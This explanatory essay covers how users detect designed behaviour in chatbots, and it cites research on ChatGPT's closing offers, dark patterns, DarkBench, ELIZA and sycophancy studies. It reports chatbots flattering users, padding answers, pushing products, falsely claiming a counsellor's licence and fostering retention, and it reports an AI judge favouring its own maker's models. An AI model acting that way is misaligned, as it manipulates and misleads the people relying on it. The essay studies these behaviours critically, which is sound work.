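# How users detect designed behaviour in AI systems and what it does to their trust

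## What designed behaviour and trust mean here

Designed behaviour is anything an AI product does because of its maker's choices, whether it was scripted or learned in training, and whether or not the maker wanted it. In commercial products such as chatbots, voice assistants and companion apps, it includes how warmly they greet people, how readily they agree and when they suggest an upgrade. Users often take such behaviour for a spontaneous response to what they typed, but sometimes they recognize it as designed. Researchers in human-computer interaction and consumer psychology study which cues reveal the design to users and how their trust changes afterwards.

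A well-documented case is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which in 2025 began ending its answers with an offer to do more, usually phrased like "Would you like me to…". In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a daily user complained that the endings felt contrived, "like scaffolding left up after the structure is built". This user guessed that OpenAI wanted to keep people engaged and to help beginners who did not know how to continue. Another forum user, who called the habit *Continuation prompt strategy* and dated it to early 2025, interpreted it more favourably, as a way to save people typing and speed up their work. In *I can't counter the "Would you like..." question*, a third user reported that the older model GPT-4o would drop the offers on request, whereas GPT-5 only reworded them. In TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'*, a journalist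 described feeling guilty, as if leaving somebody's message unanswered, despite knowing that ChatGPT is a machine. This is a mild form of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its replies resemble a person's. The journalist found a setting for follow-up suggestions and switched it off, but the offers continued.

All four people had noticed that the behaviour was designed. They disagreed about its purpose and had no way to find out which part of the product caused it.

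### Four places where makers design behaviour

The simplest kind of design is a written script, which is a set of fixed words that appear when a rule triggers them. For example, ChatGPT displays a pop-up during long sessions that suggests a break. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a study for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, found that the pop-up has a large black button that reads "Keep chatting", while the option to leave is small, borderless text that reads "This was helpful". The wording is fixed, although OpenAI says it keeps tuning when and how the reminders appear.

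A system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider gives the model before the user's first message. The model processes it together with the conversation, so one edit can quickly change the tone for every user. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt of its GPT-5.2 Instant model to make the default personality more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Training works less directly. Developers take a model that has learned to continue text and tune it on examples of good answers. The model then produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and each round of adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's description of this process, which says the scores come "from a variety of sources". Human ratings are an important source. People compare answers,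 and a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Training strengthens whatever raters like, without anyone having to write a rule. Joshi and colleagues give the example of product advice, citing a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues which found that training on human feedback can push models towards recommending a product even when the recommendation conflicts with the model's internal assessment of it.

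Finally, product rules sit in the software around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, depending on the type and difficulty of the conversation. Once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller version takes over. By October 2025 the router was also redirecting the parts of a conversation that showed signs of acute distress. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued on the successor models. OpenAI warns users that tone or style may change in such transitions.

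Apart from the pop-up, all of this appears as the same kind of text in the same window. ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks, but that can confirm or rule out only one of the possible causes. Providers generally keep their system prompts private. The output also varies between attempts, so a single odd reply is weak evidence.

The closing offers show how much an outsider can learn about the source of a behaviour. In August 2025 an alleged copy of GPT-5's system prompt circulated online, and TechBriefly (2025) reported that it told the model to avoid "would you like me to", "if you want, I can" and several similar phrases. If the copy was genuine, the offers probably came from training and persisted despite the system prompt's instruction against them. But Dataconomy reported that users of the forum Hacker News doubted the text and suspected a decoy, in which case it tells us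 nothing about where the offers came from. The journalist's ineffective setting would also fit the training explanation, because it may have controlled suggestions that the app displays, while the model itself writes the closing question. That is a guess, and users can do little more than guess about such causes.

### Intended design and side effects

A maker's choices can produce behaviour that the maker never wanted. The best-documented example followed OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff who looked into its verbal tics found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why. Users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". Its system prompt included an instruction to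 use playful language, which explained part of the pattern. The rest came from a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, this signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

The habit then spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate as in answers with it. OpenAI also found many goblins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so engineers added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By then, a system prompt, a reward signal, recycled training data and a patch were all involved. OpenAI needed an internal audit to untangle them, so a user could not have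 done so from a single reply.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, has called training "more discovery than invention", since developers often do not know what it will produce. Product rules can also go wrong. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two settings, because users preferred faster replies. It also shortened the time at a third setting by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Users at all three settings would have seen the model deliberate less, and could not have told which changes were intended.

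It is hard to tell whether the closing offers were planned or accidental. Raters may have liked answers that ended helpfully, and training would then have strengthened the habit without anyone planning it. OpenAI may also have wanted longer conversations. On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", with "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" among its examples, but did not say what had caused it. An offer to continue is not always an attempt to hold the user's attention. OpenAI tells developers that its current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear, as a careful assistant would. An accidental side effect also becomes a deliberate choice once the maker knows about it and ships it anyway.

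### Dark patterns, from web pages to chatbots

Designers had terms for self-serving design long before chatbots. The British designer Harry Brignull coined "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that websites use to get people to do things they would not otherwise do, such as buying an item that the shop slipped into their basket. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Colin Gray and colleagues sorted these tricks into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. A 2020 study of 240 popular mobile apps found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them.

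Investigators can take a screenshot of a pre-ticked box, but a chatbot's equivalent may exist only in the words it generates for one person, so researchers had to prompt chatbots to produce it. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to do this in *DarkBench*. They took three categories from earlier work: brand bias (favouring the maker's own products), user retention (fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is) and sneaking (changing the meaning of a text while claiming only to summarize or rephrase it). They added three for language models: sycophancy (agreeing with or praising the user regardless of merit), posing as a person, and harmful content. They gave every prompt to 14 models. Three of these models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then judged the 9,240 replies, and human experts checked samples. On brand bias, the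 Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the other two judges were.

The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of the replies on average, with individual models between 30% and 61%. Sneaking was the most frequent at 79% and sycophancy the least frequent at 13%. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to elicit the behaviour. In one, the user asks the chatbot to talk every day because it seems friendly, and a model that gladly agrees counts as practising user retention. The 48% therefore measures how readily models produce dark patterns when prompted to, and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user meets one. The test also left out the finished products' system prompts, which are one place where a company that wanted such behaviour would put it.

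*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories, 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English, and nearly 40 newer models, most of which now have successors. The average rate was 28% to 29%, down from 48% in the first test, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the prompts, categories and judges all changed. The rate for user retention fell less, from 77% to between 72% and 75%.

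The Center for Democracy and Technology study took another route. Joshi and colleagues collected dark patterns that researchers had already named in other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in real products. They arrived at 37 patterns in five groups:

- exploiting users' data and the chatbot's memory
- misleading them about information or about what the chatbot is
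- weakening their autonomy to keep them engaged
- simulating social and emotional connection
- pressing them to spend money

The result is a list of possibilities, with more evidence for some than for others. The study found no case so far of some entries, such as charging users to avoid losing what they have built up with a chatbot. Others have clear examples, including the closing offers. Joshi and colleagues classify these offers as infinite scrolling, the social media feature that keeps supplying content so that a user never reaches an end, though they grant that follow-up questions can help. Luria made the comparison in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*: "Instead of infinite scroll, we get a follow-up action after each prompt."

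Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern requires intent. Under Gray's 2018 definition, designers knowingly use psychology against the user's interest, and Liu and colleagues define dark patterns as practices that "intentionally mislead users". *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, Zinke-Wehlmann's 2026 review of 28 studies, draws instead on a framework by Carroll and colleagues in which manipulation does not depend on the designer's intent. A model may manipulate because its training rewarded engagement, or because it imitates manipulative text in its training data. The review also describes an experiment in which Krauß and colleagues gave language models neutral instructions to build websites. The sites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern that nobody had requested, such as a hard-to-find opt-out.

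Joshi and colleagues judge dark patterns by their effect on the user, not by intent. They add that these patterns differ between platforms, which suggests that design choices shape them even when no one planned the particular sentence. Kran and colleagues found that models from one developer resemble each other, and suggest that a company's values may influence its models' behaviour. That inference is shaky because, as they note, models from one developer also share training data and methods.

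For chatbots, defining dark patterns by their effect works better than defining them by intent. Under a strict intent test, no benchmark could identify a dark pattern, because replies don't show what the developer intended. Only internal documents could establish that. But without intent, we need another way to separate dark patterns from quirks, and the natural one is to ask whose interest the behaviour serves. The goblins count as a quirk because they served nobody's interest, while a chatbot that makes leaving awkward serves the company that wants the user to stay.

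### Trust, reliance and calibration

Intent matters a good deal to users because trust is partly a judgement about motives. Many researchers start from the definition in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of how people work with automated systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces. The two often go together, but an employee may rely on a chatbot without trusting it because their firm requires them to use it, and a writer who trusts a chatbot may still prefer to work alone.

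Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Researchers test this by checking whether people follow advice more often when it is right. A fall in trust can be an improvement if a person trusted the system too much and accepted its errors, but it can be a loss if it leads them to reject good help. Lee and See also asked how closely trust follows changes in the system's ability, and whether people trust particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. Chatbots make it difficult to match trust to ability this closely, because the same chat window may switch between stronger and weaker models from one message to the next.

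To calibrate their trust, people need a mental model, which is an idea of how the system works that lets them predict what it will do. The forum user who told GPT-5 to stop its closing offers expected this to work because GPT-4o had followed that instruction, but GPT-5 did not.

Lee and See distinguished trust based on how well a system performs, how it works, and why its makers built it. The makers' purpose rarely causes trouble with an autopilot, because the manufacturer, the airline and the pilot all want the aircraft to land safely. A chatbot company also wants subscriptions, personal data or time spent, so users may trust the system's competence and the company's motives to different degrees. A user may find ChatGPT's answers accurate and still resent its closing offers as a bid for attention. Sycophancy damages both kinds of trust, because praise that a model gives to everyone is useless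 as a judgement of anyone's work. Trust in motives is also harder to calibrate, because users can't check a company's intentions the way they can check an answer against the facts.

Trust in the model also differs from trust in the company. Joshi and colleagues told Meta's chatbot that they wanted to share a secret and asked it to promise not to tell anyone. It replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." But Meta controls who reads the conversation, and employees of chatbot companies may routinely open chat logs for moderation and research. Anyone reassured by that reply was relying on the company's data policy. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, some users grieved for the model, though its retirement was the company's decision. If people are asked in a survey whether they trust ChatGPT, their answers could refer to either the model or the company.

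## Why people take a program for a mind, and how the impression breaks

Sixty years before users grieved for GPT-4o, people confided in ELIZA, a far less fluent program that did little more than rearrange their own sentences. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it between 1964 and 1966. The way people responded to it became known as the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum published the program's rules, so we can separate what ELIZA did from what its users read into it, which is much harder with a language model.

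### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA took its rules from a script, a separate file that programmers could edit or replace. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966), the paper that introduced the program, contains a conversation in which the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA's reply is "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". It reads like a gentle prompt, and the program produced it in four steps:

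1. It scanned the sentence from left to right for keywords. It reached the comma without finding one, so it discarded "Well".
2. It swapped first-person and second-person words, which turned the rest into "your boyfriend made you come here". "My" was also the only keyword in the sentence, so the program turned to the rules for "my".
3. It tried the keyword's decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. The first required a family word such as "mother", and "boyfriend" was not on the list. The next, written (0 YOUR 0), accepts any words before and after "your". Part 3 was therefore "boyfriend made you come here".
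4. It filled in a reassembly template attached to that rule. The first template was (YOUR 3), which gave the reply.

When a sentence contained several keywords, the program started with the one the script ranked highest. When the same pattern came up again, it used the next template on the list to avoid repeating itself too soon.

That rotation could look like tact. When the user goes on to mention being depressed, ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. The script attaches this line to the words sad, unhappy, depressed and sick. The user then admits to being unhappy, and ELIZA asks whether coming here will help. The program had only moved from the first template to the second, but a reader sees a therapist who sympathizes and then turns to the treatment.

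The most impressive line comes last. The user has said that their father is afraid of everybody, ELIZA asks what else comes to mind, and the user types "Bullies", which matches no keyword. The program usually answered unmatched input with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". But DOCTOR also had a small memory. When "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, the program put the sentence into a second template and stored the result. Here it prints the stored line, which asks whether this has anything to do with the user's boyfriend making them come here. It looks as if a therapist has connected the bullies with the boyfriend. The games scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin points out in *EP 2.2* (2008), part of a draft book, that the line was a fallback for input the program could not match. Weizenbaum wrote in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that any continuity a reader perceives before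 that last line is an illusion, because each reply responds only to the sentence just before it.

The published ELIZA conversation is better evidence of how the program worked than of how people used it. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of a team studying ELIZA's history, found that somebody had tidied the text before publication. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with their father, where the published text has their mother. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. The program's replies seem authentic, since engineers who restarted the original program in 2024 reproduced the published conversations almost exactly. But Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, and the replies quickly got worse when users did step out of it.

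### What the user supplied

The therapist's role excused the program's ignorance. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum observed that this assumption, whether or not it is true, preserves the patient's sense of being understood. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, quotes an interview in which he compared the effect to cocktail party conversation, where people respond to remarks they don't fully understand.

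Weizenbaum acknowledged that DOCTOR's design encouraged people to take it for a mind. He wrote that one of its main aims was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing the program's misunderstandings. Users today suspect that ChatGPT's closing offers are also meant to keep them talking, though Weizenbaum, unlike OpenAI, was not selling subscriptions.

Weizenbaum's best-known evidence is a story about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he told the story to show how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he told it again as a warning, and wrote that even short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story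 does not strongly support either reading, because anyone typing about private matters might want their employer to stop looking, whatever they think of the machine.

Still, people did talk to ELIZA as if it understood them, and researchers have explained this in different ways. Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, had already studied how people interpret random replies. For an experiment in the late 1950s, published in 1967, he recruited students for what he described as research into alternatives to psychotherapy. Each student used a microphone to ask an unseen counsellor yes-or-no questions about a serious personal problem, received a random answer to each, and reflected on it before asking the next.

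The students still took the answers as advice. Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, a study of Garfinkel's archive, report that students often felt they knew immediately what the counsellor meant. If an answer puzzled them, they asked another question to find out what the counsellor had in mind. According to Wardrip-Fruin, when answers contradicted each other, students decided that the counsellor had changed their mind after learning more, or had some deeper purpose.

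Garfinkel thought such people were doing the work that every conversation depends on, and he did not consider them deluded. We assume that the other party is competent until they show otherwise, and we use each new remark to reinterpret earlier ones. He experimented with ELIZA in 1967 and 1968, and argued that the program supplied only half of each exchange and the user had to supply the rest. Eisenmann and colleagues report that he thought this extra effort made people more invested in the conversation and more satisfied with it. The counselling experiment is a limited guide to chatbots, however, because the students believed that a person was answering.

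*Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, reviews experiments in which experienced computer users applied social rules to computers without believing that the machines had minds. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they entered them on that same computer than when they used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. Yet participants in these studies denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

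Nass and Moon therefore rejected the idea that people sincerely believe computers to be human. They argued that certain cues, such as language, turn-taking and a role that a person would normally fill, trigger habits learned with other people. Users follow these habits without considering whether they apply, which is what Nass and Moon meant by "mindless". ELIZA offered all of these cues. If this explanation is right, knowing that ELIZA is a program gives users little protection, because the habits don't depend on believing it is human. But the experiments mostly measured reactions such as giving a computer a generous rating, which is very different from telling it about an unhappy relationship.

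Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, described a more deliberate response in *The Second Self* (1984), based on interviews and observations of computer users. Experienced ELIZA users learned how to phrase their remarks to get either sensible replies or nonsense. In a passage that Wardrip-Fruin quotes in *EP 2.3* (2008), Turkle wrote that some people tried hard to expose ELIZA as a "mere machine", but that "many more do the opposite". They avoided questions they knew would confuse the program, and Turkle thought they wanted to preserve the illusion that it could respond to them.

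Wardrip-Fruin suggests another motive, based on Janet Murray's work on digital storytelling. Murray treated ELIZA as a character in a play, and an audience can enjoy a character without believing it is real. On either reading, users had to understand something about the program to protect it from failure. It is uncertain how common this was, since "many more" was Turkle's impression and she gave no count in that passage.

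### How continued play exposes the program

Many accounts of ELIZA describe only the first few minutes of use, which was often all that early users had because computer time was scarce. Weizenbaum noted in 1976 that people who could not probe the program's limits were bound to credit it with more power than it had. Wardrip-Fruin, who used a version of ELIZA as a teenager, describes what happens when people have time to play. One thing they try is typing that ELIZA is going to repeat their words as a question. ELIZA then asks what makes them think it is going to repeat their words as a question.

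The DOCTOR script builds the reply from a template, "What makes you think I am", which it applies to sentences containing "you are". The template is hard to notice when somebody types "You are very helpful", because the result is a reasonable question, but it becomes visible when they type a prediction about the template itself.

Wardrip-Fruin argues that the way a system breaks down often reflects the process underneath. ELIZA works by echoing what people type, and the echoing becomes obvious when it fails. A user who notices this has learned something about the program's rules and can begin to predict its next reply. Users could type anything, which made ELIZA seem intelligent at first but also let them discover that it was not.

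In 1969 Garfinkel and a student, William Korn, looked for such failures by running conversational scripts on LYRIC, a teaching program at the University of California, Los Angeles. In one session that Eisenmann and colleagues reproduce, Garfinkel typed little except "Uh", "Well" and long rows of dots. LYRIC's replies included a claim to understand perfectly and a question about whether he had always felt that way. It finally printed that its opinion wasn't important, and then "MACHINE DOWN". A person would probably have waited or asked what was wrong, but the program treated every pause as a statement. Garfinkel valued the breakdown because it revealed expectations that people overlook while a conversation is going well.

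A single odd reply may not break the impression. Weizenbaum suggested that a baffling answer can even improve a speaker's opinion of their partner, because the speaker thinks of a cleverer interpretation to make sense of it. In his account, the whole impression collapses once these interpretations become too elaborate or contradict each other. The collapse would then be fairly sudden. This fits the way Garfinkel's students explained away contradictions, but Weizenbaum offered it as an observation and did not measure when the collapse occurred.

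Designers can delay the breakdown by restricting what people can try. Garfinkel's counsellor could only say yes or no. Wardrip-Fruin thinks the illusion would have failed if the counsellor had drawn random answers from a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy with a slightly larger stock of replies, because too many of the replies would have been inappropriate. Similarly, he says that keeping the public away from software that selects people for financial surveillance stops them from gaming it, but also from finding out how unintelligent it may be.

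Designers can also make a system's limits visible from the start. Weizenbaum did this in a later version of ELIZA, which could calculate. When a user requested the area of a ball, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle and, if told no, suggested a sphere. When it could not interpret a request, it printed that it did not understand. In *Three Play Effects*, Wardrip-Fruin uses the city-building game SimCity as a model for this kind of design, because people come to understand the simulation by playing with it. He contrasts it with Tale-Spin, a 1976 story generator that could work through several possible outcomes before a character decided to lie. The printed story showed none of that reasoning, and critics judged the program by its clumsy prose. A system's output can therefore make it seem simpler than it is, as well as more intelligent.

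### Why a language model breaks differently

A language model builds a reply piece by piece, choosing likely continuations according to patterns it learned in training, so it has no list of templates to exhaust. If a user tries the tests that exposed ELIZA in a line or two, such as typing a row of dots or predicting that the program will repeat their words as a question, the model can usually produce a new and sensible response.

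Asking the model about itself doesn't settle the matter either. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA had become sentient, and published an interview with it as evidence. In a passage that Eisenmann and colleagues quote, he asked how LaMDA differed from ELIZA. The model's answer described ELIZA as a collection of keywords linked to stored phrases, and LaMDA as using language with understanding. This was a fair summary of ELIZA, but the claim about LaMDA was not evidence of understanding, since a model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whether or not it is true.

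Users are more likely to recognize a language model by phrases and rhetorical moves that training has made unusually frequent. A single offer of further help at the end of a ChatGPT reply is unremarkable. To notice that it is a pattern, users have to read many replies and have some idea of how often a person would write the same thing.

Wardrip-Fruin's idea still applies to these habits, but they reveal less about their cause. ELIZA's echo can be traced to a particular line in its script, whereas a model's favourite word, such as ChatGPT's "goblin", shows only that something in its design made the word likely. Some products combine scripted and generated text. Anyone who sees ChatGPT's break reminder twice can recognize it as a script, while the model's replies vary.

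### Does explaining a program dissolve its magic?

Weizenbaum wrote his 1966 paper to dispel the illusion by explaining how ELIZA worked, without waiting for users to discover its limits. He began with the claim that once somebody explains a program in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and no longer regards the program as intelligent. Weizenbaum added that few programs had ever needed this reassessment more.

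An experimenter could test the claim by explaining the program's rules to one group of users but not to a similar group, then having both use the program. If Weizenbaum was right, the first group should credit the program with less understanding. A stronger version of the claim would predict that they also confide in it less and are less likely to follow its suggestions. Weizenbaum's paper reports no such comparison.

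Weizenbaum's secretary is a poor test of his claim that explaining a program removes its magic. She knew that ELIZA was a computer program, but neither version of the story mentions anyone explaining its rules to her. Turkle's users are stronger evidence against the claim. They had learned enough about the rules to avoid confusing the program, and many used that knowledge to keep the conversation convincing. If ELIZA had any magic for them, understanding it did not remove all of it.

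Some evidence also supports Weizenbaum. Wardrip-Fruin explained that he lost interest in ELIZA because a system prone to breakdown is only as interesting as the process it reveals, and ELIZA's process is mostly a set of substitutions. Others may also have lost interest and stopped using it. Turkle would have had fewer chances to observe them than people who kept using it, so her impression of what most users did may be skewed.

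Part of the disagreement comes from the word "magic", which can mean either a belief that the program understands or the enjoyment and comfort of talking to it. Turkle's users may have given up the belief and kept the enjoyment. Nass and Moon's account similarly predicts that people who accept the explanation will go on being polite out of habit. Garfinkel's objection goes further. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he agreed that Weizenbaum could say exactly what ELIZA did to any piece of text, but he compared the conversation to a performance by two violinists, in which one part makes sense only together with the other. On this view, explaining the program's rules leaves out the user's contribution, which is what made the conversation meaningful.

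It is also unclear whether anyone can explain a language model the way Weizenbaum had in mind, by reducing it to procedures that an observer could follow one by one. The largest ELIZA script at the time had about 50 keywords, while a language model has billions of learned numerical values. Someone who hears that it predicts the next word is unlikely to conclude that they could have written it. Lemoine's technical background did not stop him from believing that LaMDA was sentient. His critics replied that he had misunderstood the technology. If so, his case does not contradict Weizenbaum's claim, which applies only to people who have understood the explanation. A fair test on modern chatbots would have to check first that people understood the explanation, and then measure separately what they believe about the system and how they treat it.

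## The signs by which users notice a design

Language models rarely fail as plainly as ELIZA did, so users rely on subtler signs, such as praise that comes too easily or a product link they didn't ask for. Two studies describe these signs in detail. In one, interviewers showed people prepared conversations and asked what they noticed. The other collected Reddit posts by people who had grown suspicious of ChatGPT on their own, some of whom had invented tests to check their suspicions.

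### What people notice when someone asks them to look

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 for *The Siren Song of LLMs*. The recruitment advertisement did not mention manipulation. The researchers had identified 11 dark patterns that a chatbot could carry out through conversation alone, based on earlier research and 482 reported incidents. For each pattern, participants read a scenario with a manipulative reply and a neutral reply side by side, then said which reply they preferred and whether they saw manipulation. The table gives three patterns that most participants noticed and three that many missed.

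| Pattern | What the manipulative reply did | Participants who noticed, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | Turned sexual while playing a Disney princess for a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Brand favouritism | Recommended particular Amazon products to someone who wanted to sleep better | 31 |
| Simulated authority | Claimed to be a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 |
| Interaction padding | Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 |
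| Excessive flattery | Placed the user's IQ in the top 1–2% of the population | 17 |
| Opaque training data | Summarized a paywalled article without revealing where the text came from | 15 |

These counts don't show how noticeable each tactic is in general, because each one appeared in only one scenario. Almost anyone would object to a chatbot that makes sexual advances to a child, but a companion app that is slightly too affectionate towards an adult might go unnoticed. Padding is the closest match to ChatGPT's closing offers, since Shi and colleagues' definition includes excessive follow-up questions. Fifteen of the 34 participants did not flag it.

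The study gives two recognition rates that seem to conflict. The average participant recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%), and individuals ranged from two to all 11. But the study also reports a rate of 82.9%, or 310 of 374 judgements, with 34 people each judging 11 scenarios. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure includes cases in which a participant recognized the pattern only after the moderator defined it.

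The figure of 310 probably includes patterns that participants recognized only later. If it counted only what they noticed at first, they would have missed 64 patterns in total, but the misses add up to at least 74. The six patterns in the table account for 62. Two others, a slanted political answer and the use of personal details from past conversations, add at least 12, because the paper's analysis of recognized cases includes only 27 and 29 participants for them. For flattery, that analysis includes 25 participants, although only 17 noticed it at first. One participant said they would not have realized that the flattering reply was manipulative "if it wasn't pointed out", yet the paper also quotes this person among those who recognized the flattery and preferred it anyway. The paper does not explain the difference between the two rates, but 68% is the better estimate of what participants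 noticed for themselves.

Even 68% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the moderator had asked participants to judge whether replies were manipulative, and they had a neutral reply for comparison. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people who worked on real problems with a sycophantic chatbot largely failed to notice the sycophancy.

### What made participants suspicious

Some of the clearest signs were breaches of rules that people already apply to one another. Participants objected when a chatbot falsely claimed to have a counsellor's licence, asked uninvited intimate questions, or brought up a user's private history. One complained that it knew "too much detail" about them. People can react this way without understanding language models, because the same behaviour would be alarming in a stranger.

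Participants also became suspicious when a reply seemed to serve someone else's interests. The Amazon links looked like advertising. In another scenario, a user asked whether Joe Biden could still be replaced on the 2024 ballot and received a politically slanted answer. One participant thought the answer was meant to make them feel bad about one party, and admitted that if they had been on the other side they would "be happy and believe it and tell people". This suggests users notice political bias mainly when it goes against their own views.

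Other signs came from the quality of the help. Participants noticed padding when it wasted their time and flattery when the praise came without reasons. Some suspected the chatbot had partly invented a list of academic references, because it seemed to be trying too hard to sound authoritative.

Past encounters with chatbots helped participants notice the designs. The participant who most readily doubted the references had often followed ChatGPT's links and found articles that did not match its claims. Another was wary of the product recommendations because a chatbot had previously answered their request for product advice with "random Amazon links". A chatbot had once asked a third participant an unexpected personal question about their boss during a conversation about careers.

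Shi and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well participants said they understood AI, which averaged 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 5, and how well they recognised manipulation. Two participants who rated themselves 1 and 2 accepted manipulative replies as fact, but they were not part of a wider trend. With only 34 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and self-ratings may measure confidence as much as knowledge. Still, having met a particular trick before may help users more than knowing roughly how a model works.

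### Why flattery and long answers seem normal

Many participants saw the manipulative reply clearly but considered it ordinary chatbot behaviour. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. A participant called this "heart-warming" until they read the more cautious reply and wondered what would happen if the decision was wrong. Others took a long answer to be a thorough one. Because people expect an assistant to be friendly and helpful, extra friendliness or help does not seem unusual.

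Concentrating on a task had a similar effect. The padded reply contained the solution to the coding bug, and some participants reported that everything was fine. Others noticed something odd but did not trust their own reaction. One said that the chatbot's personal question "crossed a line and made me uncomfortable", but did not call it manipulative.

Earlier research on websites found a similar difference between blatant and subtle designs. In an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz, cited by Shi and colleagues, mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, while the mild ones often went unnoticed. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told 404 Media that chatbot dark patterns are mostly "small and incremental aspects of each interaction", which would make them easy to get used to.

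Flattery is also harder to detect in personal conversations. If a chatbot praises a wrong answer in arithmetic, the user can check the sum. But as Cheng (2025) points out, personal questions have no agreed correct answer, so it is hard to tell from one reply whether a chatbot is being sycophantic. A chatbot can even flatter by disagreeing, because a user who says they think they did something wrong may be hoping to hear that they did not.

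### Recognizing a pattern and preferring it anyway

When participants recognized the manipulative reply, they still preferred it in 57 of 310 cases (18.4%). Only one of the 31 people who recognized brand favouritism preferred that reply, compared with eight of 25 for flattery and ten of 19 for opaque training data.

Part of this preference was for the information that came with the manipulation. In the flattery scenario, the user asked for an honest estimate of their IQ. The flattering reply gave a range of 130 to 140, while in the neutral reply the AI explained that it could not make a reliable estimate. One participant who preferred the flattering reply did not entirely believe it but wanted a number. The summary of the paywalled article also gave people something useful for free. One participant thought such summaries might be bad for the economy and society but still preferred to have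 one. The pairs therefore don't show how many people would choose flattery over an equally informative answer without it.

Some participants enjoyed the manipulation itself. One described the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The same person had been uncomfortable with the chatbot's personal question but thought such questions could be fun for someone chatting for entertainment. People who objected talked about checking other sources or telling the chatbot they did not want to buy anything, though several doubted that users could do much.

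Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For the dubious references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company.

### Tests that ChatGPT users invented

Shi and colleagues chose the patterns and supplied a neutral reply for comparison. Outside a study, users have to become suspicious and find their own comparison. *AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how users do this on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from July to December 2025, and paraphrased every quotation to protect the writers' anonymity. Such posts can't show how common it is for users to notice a design, because people who noticed nothing had no reason to write about it.

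Repeated phrases were often the first sign users noticed. One programmer complained that every answer opened by praising the question, including one that credited them with truly understanding React, a tool for building web pages. Others recognized openings such as "Perfect" and "Excellent", or the closing offer to do more. The repetition made people suspect that the praise had nothing to do with what they had written.

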